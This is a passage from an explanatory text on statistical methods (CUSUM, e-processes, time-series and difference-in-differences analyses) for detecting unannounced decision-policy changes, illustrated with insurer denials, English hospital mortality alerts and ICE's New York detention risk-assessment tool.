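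Dividing a threshold of h = 5 by this gain gives an estimate of about 240 requests before an alarm. The actual average is closer to 205, because the sum can't fall below zero, which limits how much early runs of approvals can lower it. This floor matters even more before the shift. Without it, a long run of normal decisions would push the sum far below zero, and it would take longer to reach the threshold once the policy became stricter.

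The chart also works with monthly counts. In the version that Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe, each month adds 2 × (z − 1) to the sum, where z is the number of standard deviations by which the month's result exceeds its expected value. They mention thresholds of 3 for an alert and 5 for an alarm. In the twelve-month example, the sum stays at zero through July, rises to 2.4 in August and reaches 6.3 in September, so the CUSUM raises an alarm in the second month after the change. The control chart raises no alarm by December. The last month at zero also gives a rough date for the change, here the end of July.

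### Adjusting the chart for case mix

A simple CUSUM can raise an alarm just because an insurer received harder requests. Steiner and colleagues solved this by giving each case its own expected probability p, which an analyst can estimate from earlier records with the regression methods already described. The score becomes

W = y × ln R − ln(1 − p + R × p)

where y is 1 for a denial and 0 for an approval. R is the odds ratio the chart is designed to detect. The odds of a denial are p/(1 − p), so a rise from 5% to 10% takes them from 1/19 to 1/9, and R is 19/9, or 2.11. With p = 5%, the formula gives the same scores as before, 0.693 and −0.054.

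The adjustment gives more weight to unexpected decisions. UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4% of skilled nursing requests in 2019 and 43.6% of requests for inpatient rehabilitation. With those rates as the expected probabilities and R still at 2.11, a denied nursing request adds 0.73 and a denied rehabilitation request adds 0.35. An approval subtracts 0.02 for nursing and 0.40 for rehabilitation. If the share of rehabilitation requests grew, a simple CUSUM would rise, but the adjusted one would stay near zero as long as the insurer decided each type as before.

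Steiner and colleagues tested the method on 6,994 operations at a British heart surgery center between 1992 and 1998. They used data from the first two years to estimate how the risk of death within 30 days depended on a standard score for patients' health before surgery. The estimated risks ranged from 2.5% to 86%. They then ran both kinds of chart on the remaining five years.

The unadjusted charts signaled near the end of 1994 that one experienced surgeon was doing worse, and in early 1995 that trainee surgeons were doing better than their colleagues. Both signals disappeared after adjustment, because the experienced surgeon had taken harder patients and the trainees had operated on easier ones. Someone who trusted the unadjusted charts might have investigated a surgeon whose results were normal for his patients and copied the trainees' technique.

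The expected probabilities are estimates, so Steiner and colleagues checked how much this mattered by re-estimating the risk model on 1,000 random resamples of the first two years and redrawing the charts. The trainees' result held up. The experienced surgeon's result was less certain, because the upper range of the redrawn charts briefly crossed the threshold in 1995. An auditor with a short baseline should run the same check before accusing an insurer.

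They also ran a second chart to detect a halving of the odds of death. A similar chart for insurers would show when a policy has become more lenient or the baseline was set too high. In either case the auditor should re-estimate the baseline, because a chart with too high a baseline is slow to detect a later tightening.

### Delay against false alarms

Every CUSUM eventually raises a false alarm, so analysts describe it by its average run length, the average number of cases before an alarm. The run length should be long while the policy is unchanged and short after a shift. Raising the threshold h makes it longer both before and after a shift. The table gives approximate values for the chart designed to detect a rise from 5% to 10%, at an insurer with 1,000 requests a month.

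| Threshold h | Average run length, unchanged policy | Time between false alarms | Average run length after the shift | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,300 requests | 6 weeks | 110 requests | 3 days |
| 5 | 11,000 requests | 11 months | 205 requests | 6 days |
| 8 | 230,000 requests | 19 years | 350 requests | 11 days |

Each one-point increase in the threshold h nearly triples the time between false alarms but adds only about 50 requests to the detection delay. A high threshold therefore makes sense when an investigation is expensive. These figures are for independent decisions, and autocorrelation would make false alarms more frequent.

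Steiner and colleagues chose a threshold of 4.5 for the surgery center. This gave one false alarm about every 9,600 patients, or nine years, and detected a doubling of the odds of death after an average of 215 patients. In their comparison, a CUSUM that added up observed minus expected deaths needed 485 patients to detect the same change at the same false-alarm rate.

The chart is much slower to detect shifts smaller than the one it was designed for. In the 5%-to-10% example, the sum drifts upward only if the insurer denies more than about 7.2% of requests. At h = 5, a rise from 5% to 6% would trigger an alarm after roughly 2,500 requests on average. An auditor who cares about small shifts should choose a smaller R, or run several charts and accept more false alarms.

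For an outside auditor, the wait for data will often be longer than the statistical delay. Under the draft specifications for Medicare Advantage, insurers would file their case records about two months after each quarter ends. If a chart needs six days of decisions to detect a shift on January 1, the auditor would not receive those decisions until around the end of May.

### Methods valid at any stopping time

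A CUSUM limits how often false alarms occur but not the chance of ever getting one. Anytime-valid methods limit that chance, no matter how often the analyst looks at the data or when she stops. The two main tools are e-processes and confidence sequences.

An e-process can be understood as a series of bets. The regulator starts with an imaginary dollar and bets, at fair odds, that the insurer has become stricter. In the 5%-to-10% example, each denial doubles her money and each approval reduces it by 5.3%. If the insurer still denies 5% of requests, she breaks even on average, since 0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 ≈ 1. The mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of ever reaching $20 in such a game is at most 1 in 20. The regulator can therefore check her balance after every request and announce a change if it reaches $20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

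If the stricter policy is in force from the first request, she reaches $20 after about 160 requests on average. The method does much worse if the policy changes later. After 1,000 requests under the old policy, her dollar will typically have shrunk to a few millionths of a cent. She would then need nearly 1,000 requests under the new policy to reach $20. The CUSUM, which resets at zero, would need about 205.

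She can reduce this problem by dividing her dollar into twelve equal bets and starting one each month. If the insurer becomes stricter on one of the starting dates, the bet that begins that day has to grow from 8 cents to $20, which takes about 280 requests. This is slower than the CUSUM with h = 5, but the risk of a false alarm stays below 5% however long she watches. Under an unchanged policy, that CUSUM would raise a false alarm about once every 11 months.

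An ordinary 95% confidence interval contains the true denial rate 95% of the time if the regulator fixes the date of the calculation in advance. She loses that guarantee if she waits until the figures look bad and then computes the interval. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every request, and as long as the denial rate is constant, there is a 95% chance that all of the intervals contain it. She can therefore publish the latest interval on any day. These intervals are wider than ordinary ones, at least one and a half times as wide in common versions.

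These methods are most useful when the results determine when someone reports them, for example when a regulator opens an inquiry because of a bad quarter or a journalist publishes as soon as the numbers look striking. They require a correct baseline. If the insurer starts receiving harder requests and the expected probabilities don't reflect this, the bets are no longer fair and the 5% limit no longer applies.

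### Monitoring deployed models

Developers of medical prediction models also use sequential monitoring, usually to check whether a model's predictions are still accurate. This is hard because doctors act on the predictions and so change the outcomes. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity*, give the example of a hospital system that predicts septic shock, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When the system flags a patient, doctors are more likely to give antibiotics, which may prevent the shock and make a correct prediction look wrong.

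One solution is to check the model only on patients who did not receive the extra treatment, but those patients mostly have low predicted risk, and the selection changes as doctors come to trust the system more or less. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that the approach can still work if the analyst tracks outcomes at each level of predicted risk instead of an overall error rate. This requires either that doctors' choices reveal nothing about a patient's outlook beyond the predicted risk and the past data, or that the bias from their choices stays constant over time. Their version of the CUSUM adjusts its threshold as data arrive, and they used it to look for a decline in a risk model's accuracy during the COVID-19 pandemic.

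Insurance has a similar feedback loop. If a model predicts that a patient will need 14 days of nursing care and the insurer stops paying on day 14, many patients will leave that day and the prediction will seem accurate.

Analysts must also choose what to monitor. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, compare three standards for a model that predicts whether patients will soon return to the hospital. The first requires the model's positive and negative predictions to be right often enough on average. This is easy to interpret, but good results for one group can hide a decline for another. The second applies the same test to each of several groups named in advance, which requires more data and a correction for multiple tests. The third requires that the model never be overconfident for any group of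 patients, however small. It raises alarms fastest, but an alarm may concern only a few patients, or may mean that the model was never accurate for them.

All of these checks require data on what eventually happened to each patient. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose a method called D3M that does not need true outcomes. It uses disagreement between predictive models as a warning that incoming cases have changed in a way that makes the deployed model less accurate. They designed it to ignore harmless changes in the cases and tested it on standard benchmarks and a large hospital dataset.

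An insurer could run any of these methods on its own systems, but an outside auditor usually could not. Both Feng teams' methods require each case's prediction, the action that followed and the outcome. D3M doesn't require outcomes, but it does require the case records that go into the models. In prior authorization, the true outcome would be whether the patient met the coverage criteria, and nobody establishes that for most denied requests.

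Also, the methods monitor a model's accuracy, while the auditor is looking for changes in policy. An insurer can lower the score at which it refuses to pay without affecting the model's accuracy, and a monitor of accuracy would raise no alarm. An auditor who has counts can use control charts, funnel plots and the monthly CUSUM. If she has case records that include the decision, she can use the risk-adjusted CUSUM, even if she never sees the model.

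### Large volumes and many series

Control charts share a weakness of change-point tests: at a large insurer, they treat ordinary fluctuations as significant. UnitedHealthcare received roughly 270,000 skilled nursing requests in 2022 and denied 12.6% of them. The standard deviation due to chance is √(0.126 × 0.874 / 270,000), or about 0.06 points. A rise to 12.8% the next year would be more than three standard deviations above the old rate, enough to cross the limit of an ordinary control chart. (A fixed trigger for audits, like the yearly increase that the Senate Subcommittee proposed, would ignore movements this small.)

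Statisticians call variation beyond what chance explains overdispersion. Spiegelhalter and colleagues describe two ways to allow for it. The multiplicative method takes the average of z² over a set of normal results, calls it φ, and divides every z by √φ. The additive method assumes that the true rate itself varies from one period or organization to the next, with a standard deviation τ. In its simplest form,

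z = (observed rate − expected rate) / √(s² + τ²)

where s is the standard deviation due to chance. Spiegelhalter and colleagues generally recommend the additive method because it usually fits better. As volume grows, s shrinks toward zero but τ stays the same, so the limits for a very large insurer never become absurdly narrow.

Suppose UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for skilled nursing normally varied from year to year with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. A rise from 12.6% to 12.8% would be only 0.4 standard deviations, too small to attract attention. The actual rise from 1.4% in 2019 to 12.6% in 2022 would be more than 20 standard deviations.

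The analyst has to estimate τ from past data, which may already contain the kind of change she is looking for. Spiegelhalter and colleagues limit the influence of extreme results by replacing, for instance, the top and bottom 10% with the values at those cutoffs. This works if few of the past results are abnormal. If an insurer has changed its policy every year, the estimate will include those changes as normal variation. In the discussion printed with the paper, the statistician Sheila Bird criticized the English regulator for accepting overdispersion as a nuisance when it should have tried to reduce it. She asked what caused it, since some of the variation might reflect real differences in care.

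A regulator that watches many series at once also faces many false alarms. If it tracks 20 services at each of 50 insurers, it has 1,000 series, and testing each one monthly at the 1% level would produce about 1,000 × 12 × 0.01 = 120 false alarms a year. If 20 policies changed that year and the tests caught all of them, only one alarm in seven would be genuine.

England's health care regulator faced this problem on a much larger scale. It could in principle run about 1,200 CUSUMs for each of 160 hospital trusts, or nearly 200,000 in all, though it pooled some rare conditions. With so many charts, a rule strict enough to prevent any false alarm would miss most real problems. Spiegelhalter and colleagues aimed to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. The standard procedure recalculates the threshold from each new set of results, which is hard to explain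 to a hospital. The researchers found that keeping this rate below 10% usually led to a significance threshold near 0.001, so the regulator adopted that as a fixed value. The system then produced about 30 alerts per quarter.

For the 1,000 insurance series, a threshold of 0.001 would cut the expected number of false alarms from 120 a year to 12, but it would also miss more real shifts. Ian Hunt, another participant in the discussion, complained that the paper did not address how sharply the power to find real problems tends to fall as the number of tests grows.

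The regulator must also decide what counts as normal for each series. Spiegelhalter and colleagues distinguish comparing an organization with its own past from comparing it with all the others. A chart based on an insurer's own past would catch a tightening that the whole industry adopted at the same time, but would never flag a company that had always been unusually strict. A chart based on other insurers would flag that company but miss the industry-wide tightening.

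### What hospital alarms turned out to be

English hospitals provide the longest record of what happens after such alarms. Interest in monitoring grew partly out of the case of Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed more than 200 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. Spiegelhalter and colleagues report that risk-adjusted CUSUMs could have exposed him earlier if anyone had collected and examined the data. But a pilot study that adjusted only crudely for risk also flagged many innocent doctors, including some who looked after elderly patients in care homes.

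The national system that followed in 2007 adjusted for patients' risk more carefully. Between August 2007 and July 2008, the regulator received 85 alerts. Its staff first checked whether record-keeping or case mix could explain each one, then took up 42 with the hospitals.

*National hospital mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2018) examined the regulator's files on 204 later alerts, from 2011 to 2013. A related system at Imperial College London generated these alerts by running CUSUMs on 122 diagnoses and procedures. The regulator asked hospitals to investigate 154 of the alerts, and the table shows what the hospitals reported.

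| Hospital's explanation | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in care | 51 | 33% |
| Problems in both care and coding | 55 | 36% |
| Coding only | 22 | 14% |
| Case mix | 3 | 2% |
| No improvement required | 17 | 11% |
| No review or no cause stated | 6 | 4% |

Coding or case mix alone explained 25 of the 154 alerts (about 16%). The share among all 204 alerts may have been higher, because the regulator had already dropped 50 of them, often without recording why.

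The 69% figure for problems in care probably overstates how well the alarms worked. Hospitals reviewed a median of 24 patient files per alert, and they knew they were looking for mistakes. Nobody reviewed files at hospitals without an alert for comparison. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study that found avoidable deaths at every hospital it sampled, so reviewers might find problems at almost any hospital. Hospitals thought poor care might have affected patients' outcomes in only 25% of the investigated cases. Repeated alerts for the same condition, which should be the most reliable, led hospitals to find poor care less often than single alerts did (52% against 75%).

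Some mortality alerts were probably due to chance. Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, multiplied 135 trusts by 122 conditions and by an annual false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which gives up to 17 chance alerts a year. Over about three years, chance could account for 49 of 255 alerts, or 19%.

They also found that, for the conditions that triggered alerts, the risk of death relative to expectation fell by 61% within nine months. But much of the drop came too early for the alerts to have caused it. Observed deaths fell from an average of 3.8 a month in the quarter before the alert to 2.5 in the next quarter, and hospitals typically received the letter only about three months after the alert. Some hospitals may have noticed the problem themselves. Regression to the mean would also produce this pattern, because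 the system picks out unusually bad months, which tend to be followed by better ones. For the same reason, a fall in an insurer's denial rate after an alert would not prove that the insurer had reversed a policy.

Any organization under suspicion can conveniently blame an alert on coding. That explanation was correct at the Princess Royal, where staff had started recording fewer diagnoses per patient. Mid Staffordshire, another English trust, gave the same explanation repeatedly after alerts began in mid-2007. The regulator began investigating in March 2008 and found sustained excess deaths, particularly among emergency patients, and a long list of organizational failures. The alerts at the two hospitals looked alike, and only a closer investigation of each could show whether coding was the cause.

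Steiner and colleagues recommend that an independent person with clinical knowledge examine the cases behind an alarm. If the cause is a risk factor that the model left out, the analyst should add it. In England the hospitals mostly investigated themselves. An insurer reviewing its own denials would have an even stronger interest in attributing an alarm to changes in its patients or codes.

England has since applied the CUSUM to maternity care with a stricter timetable. A system announced in NHS England's *NHS maternity signal system will spot and stop emerging safety concerns* (2025) requires a maternity unit to complete a safety check within eight working days of a signal. According to NHS England's *Annex 3*, the chart tests for a doubling of the national rate, with an amber threshold at 95% confidence and a red one at 99%. *Annex 3* also describes a signal as a prompt for investigation,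 not proof that a unit is unsafe.

The system monitors full-term stillbirths and deaths of full-term babies within 28 days of birth. NHS England's *Annex 4* explains that hospitals record these events consistently and that known medical conditions seldom cause them, so coding or case mix is less likely to trigger an alarm. The nearest equivalent in insurance would be a narrowly defined decision, such as a full denial of a first request for skilled nursing after a hip fracture.

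## Ruling out other explanations

An analyst who has adjusted for case mix and found a likely date for the policy change still has to rule out other events around that date as the cause, such as a pandemic or a new federal rule. That requires further evidence from the earlier trend, similar organizations, or counts of cases that the operator does not control.

### Extending the earlier trend

In an interrupted time series analysis, the analyst extends the trend from before a known date and measures how far the later figures depart from it. A search for change points finds a date in the series, whereas this method starts from a date known some other way, such as a software release. A common form is

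rₜ = a + b × t + c × Pₜ + d × Pₜ × (t − T) + eₜ

Here rₜ is the denial rate in month t, and T is the month of the suspected change. Pₜ is 0 before that month and 1 from then on. The analyst estimates the starting level a, the monthly trend b, the jump c at T and the change d in the trend after T. The last term, eₜ, is ordinary monthly variation.

Suppose an insurer's denial rate starts at 8%, rises by 0.1 points a month for two years, and then averages 12% in the third year. The average for the first two years is 9.15%, so a before-and-after comparison gives a rise of 2.85 points. But if the old trend had continued, the third year would have averaged 10.95%, which leaves 1.05 points that the suspected change could explain.

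The method assumes that the old trend would have continued and that nothing else happened at the same time. The second assumption often fails in insurance. Medicare Advantage plans change their benefits on January 1, and many members switch plans that day. The method therefore cannot separate the effects of a model introduced then from the effects of new enrollment.

### Comparing one insurer with others

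A comparison series helps with events that affect everybody. In a difference-in-differences analysis, the analyst subtracts the change at a similar organization from the change at the suspected one:

effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (B₂ − B₁)

A₁ and A₂ are the suspected insurer's denial rates before and after the date, and B₁ and B₂ are the comparison insurer's. The result measures the effect of the policy change only if, without the change, both rates would have moved by the same number of percentage points. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the change, but the assumption is easier to believe if the two rates moved together for several years beforehand.

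The assumption that both insurers' denial rates would otherwise have changed by the same number of points can fail when their starting rates differ. If a national event doubled every insurer's denial rate, a rate of 2% would rise by 2 points and a rate of 7% would rise by 7. Subtracting the second change from the first would give an effect of −5 points for the first insurer, although both had reacted in the same way. When the starting rates are far apart, the analyst should check whether the conclusion also holds for proportional changes.

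The Senate table of post-acute denials allows such a comparison for skilled nursing. From 2019 to 2022, UnitedHealthcare's denial rate rose by 11.2 percentage points and CVS's by 0.9, while Humana's fell by 0.8. The estimated effect is therefore 10.3 points with CVS as the comparison and 12.0 with Humana. The result is similar for proportional changes, since UnitedHealthcare's rate rose ninefold and the other two barely changed.

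This comparison is good evidence against nationwide explanations. All three companies went through the pandemic, and hospitals generally deal with several insurers. If hospitals everywhere had started requesting nursing care for patients who hardly needed it, CVS and Humana should have seen more weak requests too. The comparison does not rule out a change that affected only UnitedHealthcare's members or the hospitals that treat them.

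The pandemic also affected the comparison insurers. Humana suspended prior authorization at times, which changed the requests it reviewed. And if naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that also works for other insurers, became stricter for all of them, subtracting the comparison insurers' figures would remove part of the effect the analyst is looking for.

There is also no earlier trend to check, because the table starts in 2019. UnitedHealthcare's rate had already risen to 4.1% in 2020, the year Humana's fell sharply, so a comparison with Humana starting in 2020 would give a smaller effect. A useful margin of error isn't available either, because chance variation is tiny with hundreds of thousands of requests and the main uncertainty is how far insurers' rates diverge in ordinary years. CVS's and Humana's rates diverged by 1.7 points over the period. UnitedHealthcare's diverged from theirs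 by six or seven times as much, but two companies are too few to establish what is normal.

UnitedHealthcare also started far below the others, at 1.4%, and in 2022 it still denied a smaller share of nursing requests than CVS did. The figures could therefore also reflect an unusually lenient company moving toward industry practice. That would still be a change in decision policy, possibly an unannounced one, but it would be easier to defend.

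The other types of facility fit this explanation less well, because a company that was only catching up with Humana would have stopped much sooner. UnitedHealthcare went from 12 points below Humana to 20 points above it for inpatient rehabilitation, and from 4 points below to 22 above for long-term acute care hospitals.

### Counting cases independently

The study that found change points in New York's street stops had no figures for how many people were outdoors or how often residents asked for help. An independent measure of inputs provides this kind of information. It should respond to changes in the cases but not to the operator's decisions, and ideally someone other than the operator should collect it.

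Researchers compared daily police stops in Austin, Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Seattle just before and just after protests began over the murder of George Floyd in May 2020. Stops fell immediately in all four cities, by amounts ranging from 10% for pedestrian stops in Philadelphia to nearly 100% for traffic stops in Austin. Officers might have changed how they worked, or residents might have stayed home and asked for less help. The researchers therefore examined emergency calls to 911 in the two cities where they had that data, and concluded that lower demand for the police could not account for the whole drop.

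Emergency calls are an imperfect check because some people may have become reluctant to call the police just as officers became reluctant to stop people, and because call numbers are a poor measure of how many cars are on the road. The researchers had two further reasons to think that police behavior had changed. First, stay-at-home orders had begun about two months earlier, so the pandemic did not explain a sudden drop in late May. Second, the share of stops that ended in an arrest rose in every city. If there had only been fewer people to stop, stops and arrests should have fallen together, leaving that share about the same. Arrests at the protests could have raised it briefly, but the increase remained when the researchers excluded the first 100 days.

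For nursing care, hospital discharge records could serve the same purpose as the emergency calls. An insurer's approval decisions don't affect how many of its members leave the hospital after a stroke or a broken hip, but they do affect how many requests it receives, because doctors may stop asking for care they expect it to refuse. If discharges and the patients' recorded ability to walk or dress stay level while denials triple, a change in patients becomes a much less likely explanation.

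### Patterns that a change in cases rarely produces

A change in the mix of cases usually makes some outcomes more common and others less common. It rarely makes decisions cluster at a single value, eliminates an outcome, or causes strong and weak cases to end the same way.

When a model predicts how many days of nursing care each patient will need, stays can pile up, or bunch, on the predicted day. If reviewers judge for themselves when to stop paying, payment will end before the predicted day for some patients and after it for others. Suppose that 60 of 1,000 stays ended on exactly the predicted day last year, with about as many ending on each neighboring day, and that 240 did this year. If patients were healthier this year, they would generally leave earlier, but they would have no reason to leave on the exact day predicted for each of them. The analyst can also check where the 180 extra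 stays came from. If fewer stays now end in the days just after the predicted day, patients have probably lost days of care.

Some bunching of discharge dates has ordinary causes. Medicare patients start to pay a daily charge after day 20 of a nursing stay, and a facility that reviews patients weekly will discharge many of them on days 7, 14 and 21. The analyst should therefore measure how far each discharge falls from the model's prediction for that patient, which requires case records that include the model's output. A very accurate model would also produce bunching around its predictions, so a sudden increase in bunching is better evidence of a policy change than a high level.

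An outcome that disappears is easier to see, because total counts are enough to detect it. If an outcome never occurs in n independent decisions, its true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 1,500 decisions, that limit is 0.2%. If 15% of cases used to end that way, either the operator stopped granting that outcome or nearly all the cases that would have received it stopped arriving. An analyst should first check whether a new entry rule sends those cases elsewhere.

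Decisions can also stop varying with risk. Someone who considers each case will normally treat the strongest cases better than the weakest. A change in the case mix alters how many cases are strong or weak, but it does not by itself close the gap between their outcome rates.

### Immigration detention in New York

At the New York field office of the immigration agency ICE, an outcome disappeared and decisions also stopped varying with risk. Since January 2013, the agency has used software called the Risk Classification Assessment across the country. *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump* (Koulish and Evans, 2020) describes how it works. The software combines database records with interview answers to rate each person's danger to the public and risk of flight as low, medium or high. It then makes a recommendation, an officer agrees or disagrees, and a supervisor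 makes the final decision.

The tool originally had four possible recommendations: detain without bond, detain but allow release on bond, release, or leave the decision to a supervisor. In February 2015 ICE removed the bond recommendation, and in June 2017 it removed the release recommendation. After that, the tool could only recommend detention without bond or refer the case to a supervisor. The public learned the details after the New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) sued for the office's records.

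According to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*, a page on the class action that followed, the office released about 47% of low-risk people before June 2017 and 3% afterward. Those two percentages do not measure the same thing. Hausman (2020), in *Declaration of David Hausman*, analyzed the records for the plaintiffs. He was then a doctoral student and had worked as a lawyer for the ACLU until July 2019. Hellerstein (2020), in *Opinion & Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, reproduces his counts:

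| People rated low risk for both danger and flight | January 2013 to June 5, 2017 | June 6, 2017 to September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 874 | 322 |
| Released | 348 (40%) | 9 (3%) |
| Bond set | 61 (7%) | 3 (1%) |
| Released or bond set | 409 (47%) | 12 (4%) |

Unlike the 3%, the 47% includes people who could leave on bond. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) gives a consistent comparison of 47% to 4%. Excluding people who could leave on bond, the comparison is 40% to 3%. The rest, 53% before and 96% after, received final decisions to detain them without bond. The Intercept described nearly the same percentages as the tool's recommendations, but Hausman counted officials' decisions.

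These differences hardly affect the size of the fall. The choice of dates affects it more, as the yearly counts from Koulish and Evans show. Those counts leave out people whom the law required ICE to detain, about a third of the total. The low-risk percentages below come from Koulish and Evans's table of detention rates by risk level.

| Year | Decisions | Released | Bond set | Released or bond set | Same, low-risk people only |
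|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 5,159 | 960 | 1,112 | 40% | 56% |
| 2014 | 3,920 | 1,025 | 559 | 40% | 65% |
| 2015 | 1,926 | 116 | 45 | 8% | 24% |
| 2016 | 1,532 | 84 | 1 | 6% | 39% |
| 2017 | 2,994 | 73 | 4 | 3% | 14% |
| 2018 | 3,295 | 51 | 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 2019 (part) | 1,649 | 37 | 1 | 2% | 4% |

Across all cases, most of the decline came in 2015, two years before ICE removed the release recommendation. Treating everything before June 2017 as one period averages two lenient years with two strict ones. For low-risk people, there were two drops, in 2015 and 2017, with a partial recovery between them.

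The office set a bond for 559 people in 2014 and for one person in 2016. Supervisors could still have set bonds after the tool stopped recommending them, but they almost never did.

Decisions also almost stopped varying with risk, although the tool still sorted people into risk groups. In 2014 the office detained without bond 35% of people in the lowest-risk group and 84% of those rated high risk on both scales. In 2018 it detained 96% and 99% of people in those groups.

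### When the cases and the policy change together

ICE changed whom it arrested at about the same times as it changed the tool. In November 2014, the Obama administration announced that it would concentrate on "felons, not families." The New York office made about half as many custody decisions in 2015 as in 2014, and the share of people rated a high danger rose from 31% to 58%. Some of the fall in releases that year could therefore be due to the change in whom ICE arrested.

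In February 2017, memos from the homeland security secretary told officers to treat all immigration violations alike, whatever a person's record. The number of custody decisions nearly doubled that year, and the share of people rated a low danger rose from 16% to 29%. The plaintiffs argued that release should have become more common if officials were still considering each case. Their argument is strong with respect to danger, but many of the added people were rated a high flight risk.

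Standardization would normally separate a change in the mix of cases from a change in policy. Applying the 2014 detention rate for each risk rating to the 2018 mix of ratings gives an expected detention rate of 63%, but the actual rate was 98%. By that calculation, the change in mix explains only about 4 points of the 39-point rise since 2014.

Risk ratings from before and after February 2015 don't mean the same thing, because ICE rescored the risk categories when it dropped the bond recommendation. Drug possession, for example, went from a low-severity offense to one that produced a medium danger rating. For flight risk, the date of entry into the country largely replaced family and community ties. The share of people rated a low flight risk rose from 39% in 2014 to 84% in 2015, though new arrest priorities may explain part of the increase.

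Rescoring can hide a stricter policy. If ICE moves the most serious cases in the low-danger group to the medium group, the average danger falls in both groups, although no individual has become less dangerous. Officials applying the same standards as before would then release a larger share of each group. If the release rates stayed level instead, the officials would have become stricter, but an analyst who trusted the labels would miss the change.

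An analyst could avoid the problem by grouping people by facts that do not depend on the tool, such as convictions and years in the country, or by scoring every case with the same version of the rules. Evans and Koulish (2020) obtained those rules from the government and published the method in *Manipulating Risk*.

A simpler check works even if the categories were not stable. In 2014, none of the nine combinations of danger and flight ratings had a detention rate above 84%, so relabeling or reshuffling the same kinds of people could not have pushed the overall rate above 84% under the 2014 policy. Yet the overall rate was 92% in 2015 and 98% in 2018. If the policy had not changed, the people arrested in 2018 would have to have been riskier, on average, than the highest-risk group of 2014. That is very hard to believe, because a third of them had a low danger rating.

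### Officers who changed before the software

In 2017, officials' decisions also changed before the software did. Koulish and Evans tracked how often supervisors overrode the tool's recommendations for people it rated a low danger. The override rate climbed from about 15% in February to almost 40% in May, as officials detained people whom the tool had recommended releasing. It dropped quickly in June, when the new version stopped recommending release.

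ICE had changed the tool to match what staff were already doing, but someone who looked only at overrides after June might have concluded that staff had come to trust it. ICE had made similar changes before. According to Vice's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*, officers overrode nearly 22% of recommendations in the first year, and changes to the algorithm in 2014 cut that to 7.6%. Evans and Koulish found that ICE reclassified some traits from low to moderate danger partly to reduce overrides. A record of changes to the software is therefore needed to tell whether a falling override rate means that staff are following its recommendations more closely or that ICE has changed the recommendations to match staff decisions.

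The order of events also affects measurement of the software's effect. An analyst who treats June 2017 as the start of the stricter policy puts several months of unusually strict decisions into the "before" period. But an analyst who compares all of 2016 with all of 2018 would attribute the officers' own shift to the software.

*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) narrows the comparison to decisions close to the change on June 5, using a version of the interrupted time series called regression discontinuity in time. It estimates that removing the release recommendation cut releases, including those on bond, from around 10% to around 5% of all decisions. The wider arrests and the officers' growing strictness had started months earlier, so they would not cause a sudden drop in early June. The estimate covers only the additional effect of the software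 change.

The estimate also covers the whole update, which did more than remove the release recommendation. ICE reduced referrals to supervisors by two-thirds at the same time, and the tool began to recommend detention in more than nine cases out of ten. Hausman could not separate the effect of the new recommendations from the effect of changes to the flight-risk scores. Before the update, officers overrode well over half of the release recommendations but almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. Afterward, they overrode detention recommendations only slightly more often, and supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they did.

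### The government's answer and the settlement

The government denied that the New York office had a no-release policy. William Joyce, a deputy director of the office, said that officers considered each person individually and released those who showed that they were neither dangerous nor likely to flee. He attributed the low release rate to the mix of cases, since 2,108 of the 2,477 arrests in fiscal year 2019 involved people with a conviction or pending criminal charges, and to a nationwide rise in the number of people failing to appear at their hearings after release.

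Judge Hellerstein's reply applies to many disputes about changed rates. He pointed out that the government had given a figure for 2019 but had not shown a change. Even if 85% of arrests that year involved a criminal matter, that could explain a sudden fall in releases only if the share had been much lower before 2017, which the government did not claim. Records in the case showed that arrests of people without a criminal background had increased.

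The government also argued that the tool had increasingly left decisions to supervisors. The judge answered that this would not explain why the supervisors then refused release. The yearly counts from Koulish and Evans also contradict the government's claim, since the share of cases the tool referred to supervisors fell from 25% in 2014 to 13% in 2018.

Hellerstein did not think he needed to determine exactly when the policy changed between 2015 and 2017. He found that the plaintiffs would probably prove that the policy existed, even without a written order, and he noted that other courts had inferred policies from numbers. In one earlier case, four ICE offices had denied between 92% and 100% of parole applications over eight months, after the agency had granted parole to more than 90% of asylum seekers.

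On March 31, 2020, the judge barred the office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before June 6, 2017. Those earlier practices were already strict, with more than nine in ten people detained without bond in 2015 and 2016. The government appealed but withdrew the appeal in October 2020, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Velesaca v. Decker*.

The two sides settled in March 2022, before trial. ICE agreed to consider release in every case, including on bond or with remote monitoring, and to take into account disabilities and people's ability to pay. Officers had to be trained and to document each assessment. The plaintiffs' lawyers received regular data, which let them check whether outcomes changed.

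The ICE office released or set bond for very few people after the settlement. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE's 'No Release Policy' Is Back In Effect* (2025) cites the lawyers' statement that the office released one person and offered bond to nobody between January 2024 and February 2025. In March 2025, the lawyers asked the court to enforce the settlement. Newsday reported that Judge Hellerstein then found that the office "has not changed its policies or practices in any measurable way." Between the settlement and February 2025, it had released 0.8% of people and set a bond for another 0.4%. Those rates cover all cases and do not show how low-risk people fared. Between June 2017 and September 2019, the office had released 1.6% and set a bond for about 0.1%, so the combined rate fell from about 1.7% to 1.2%, even though bond became slightly more common.

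The judge ordered ICE to work out a compliance plan with the plaintiffs' lawyers. According to the Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law*, the court also extended its monitoring beyond the original three years by one day for every day ICE fails to comply.

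## Gaps between groups as a sign of a changed policy

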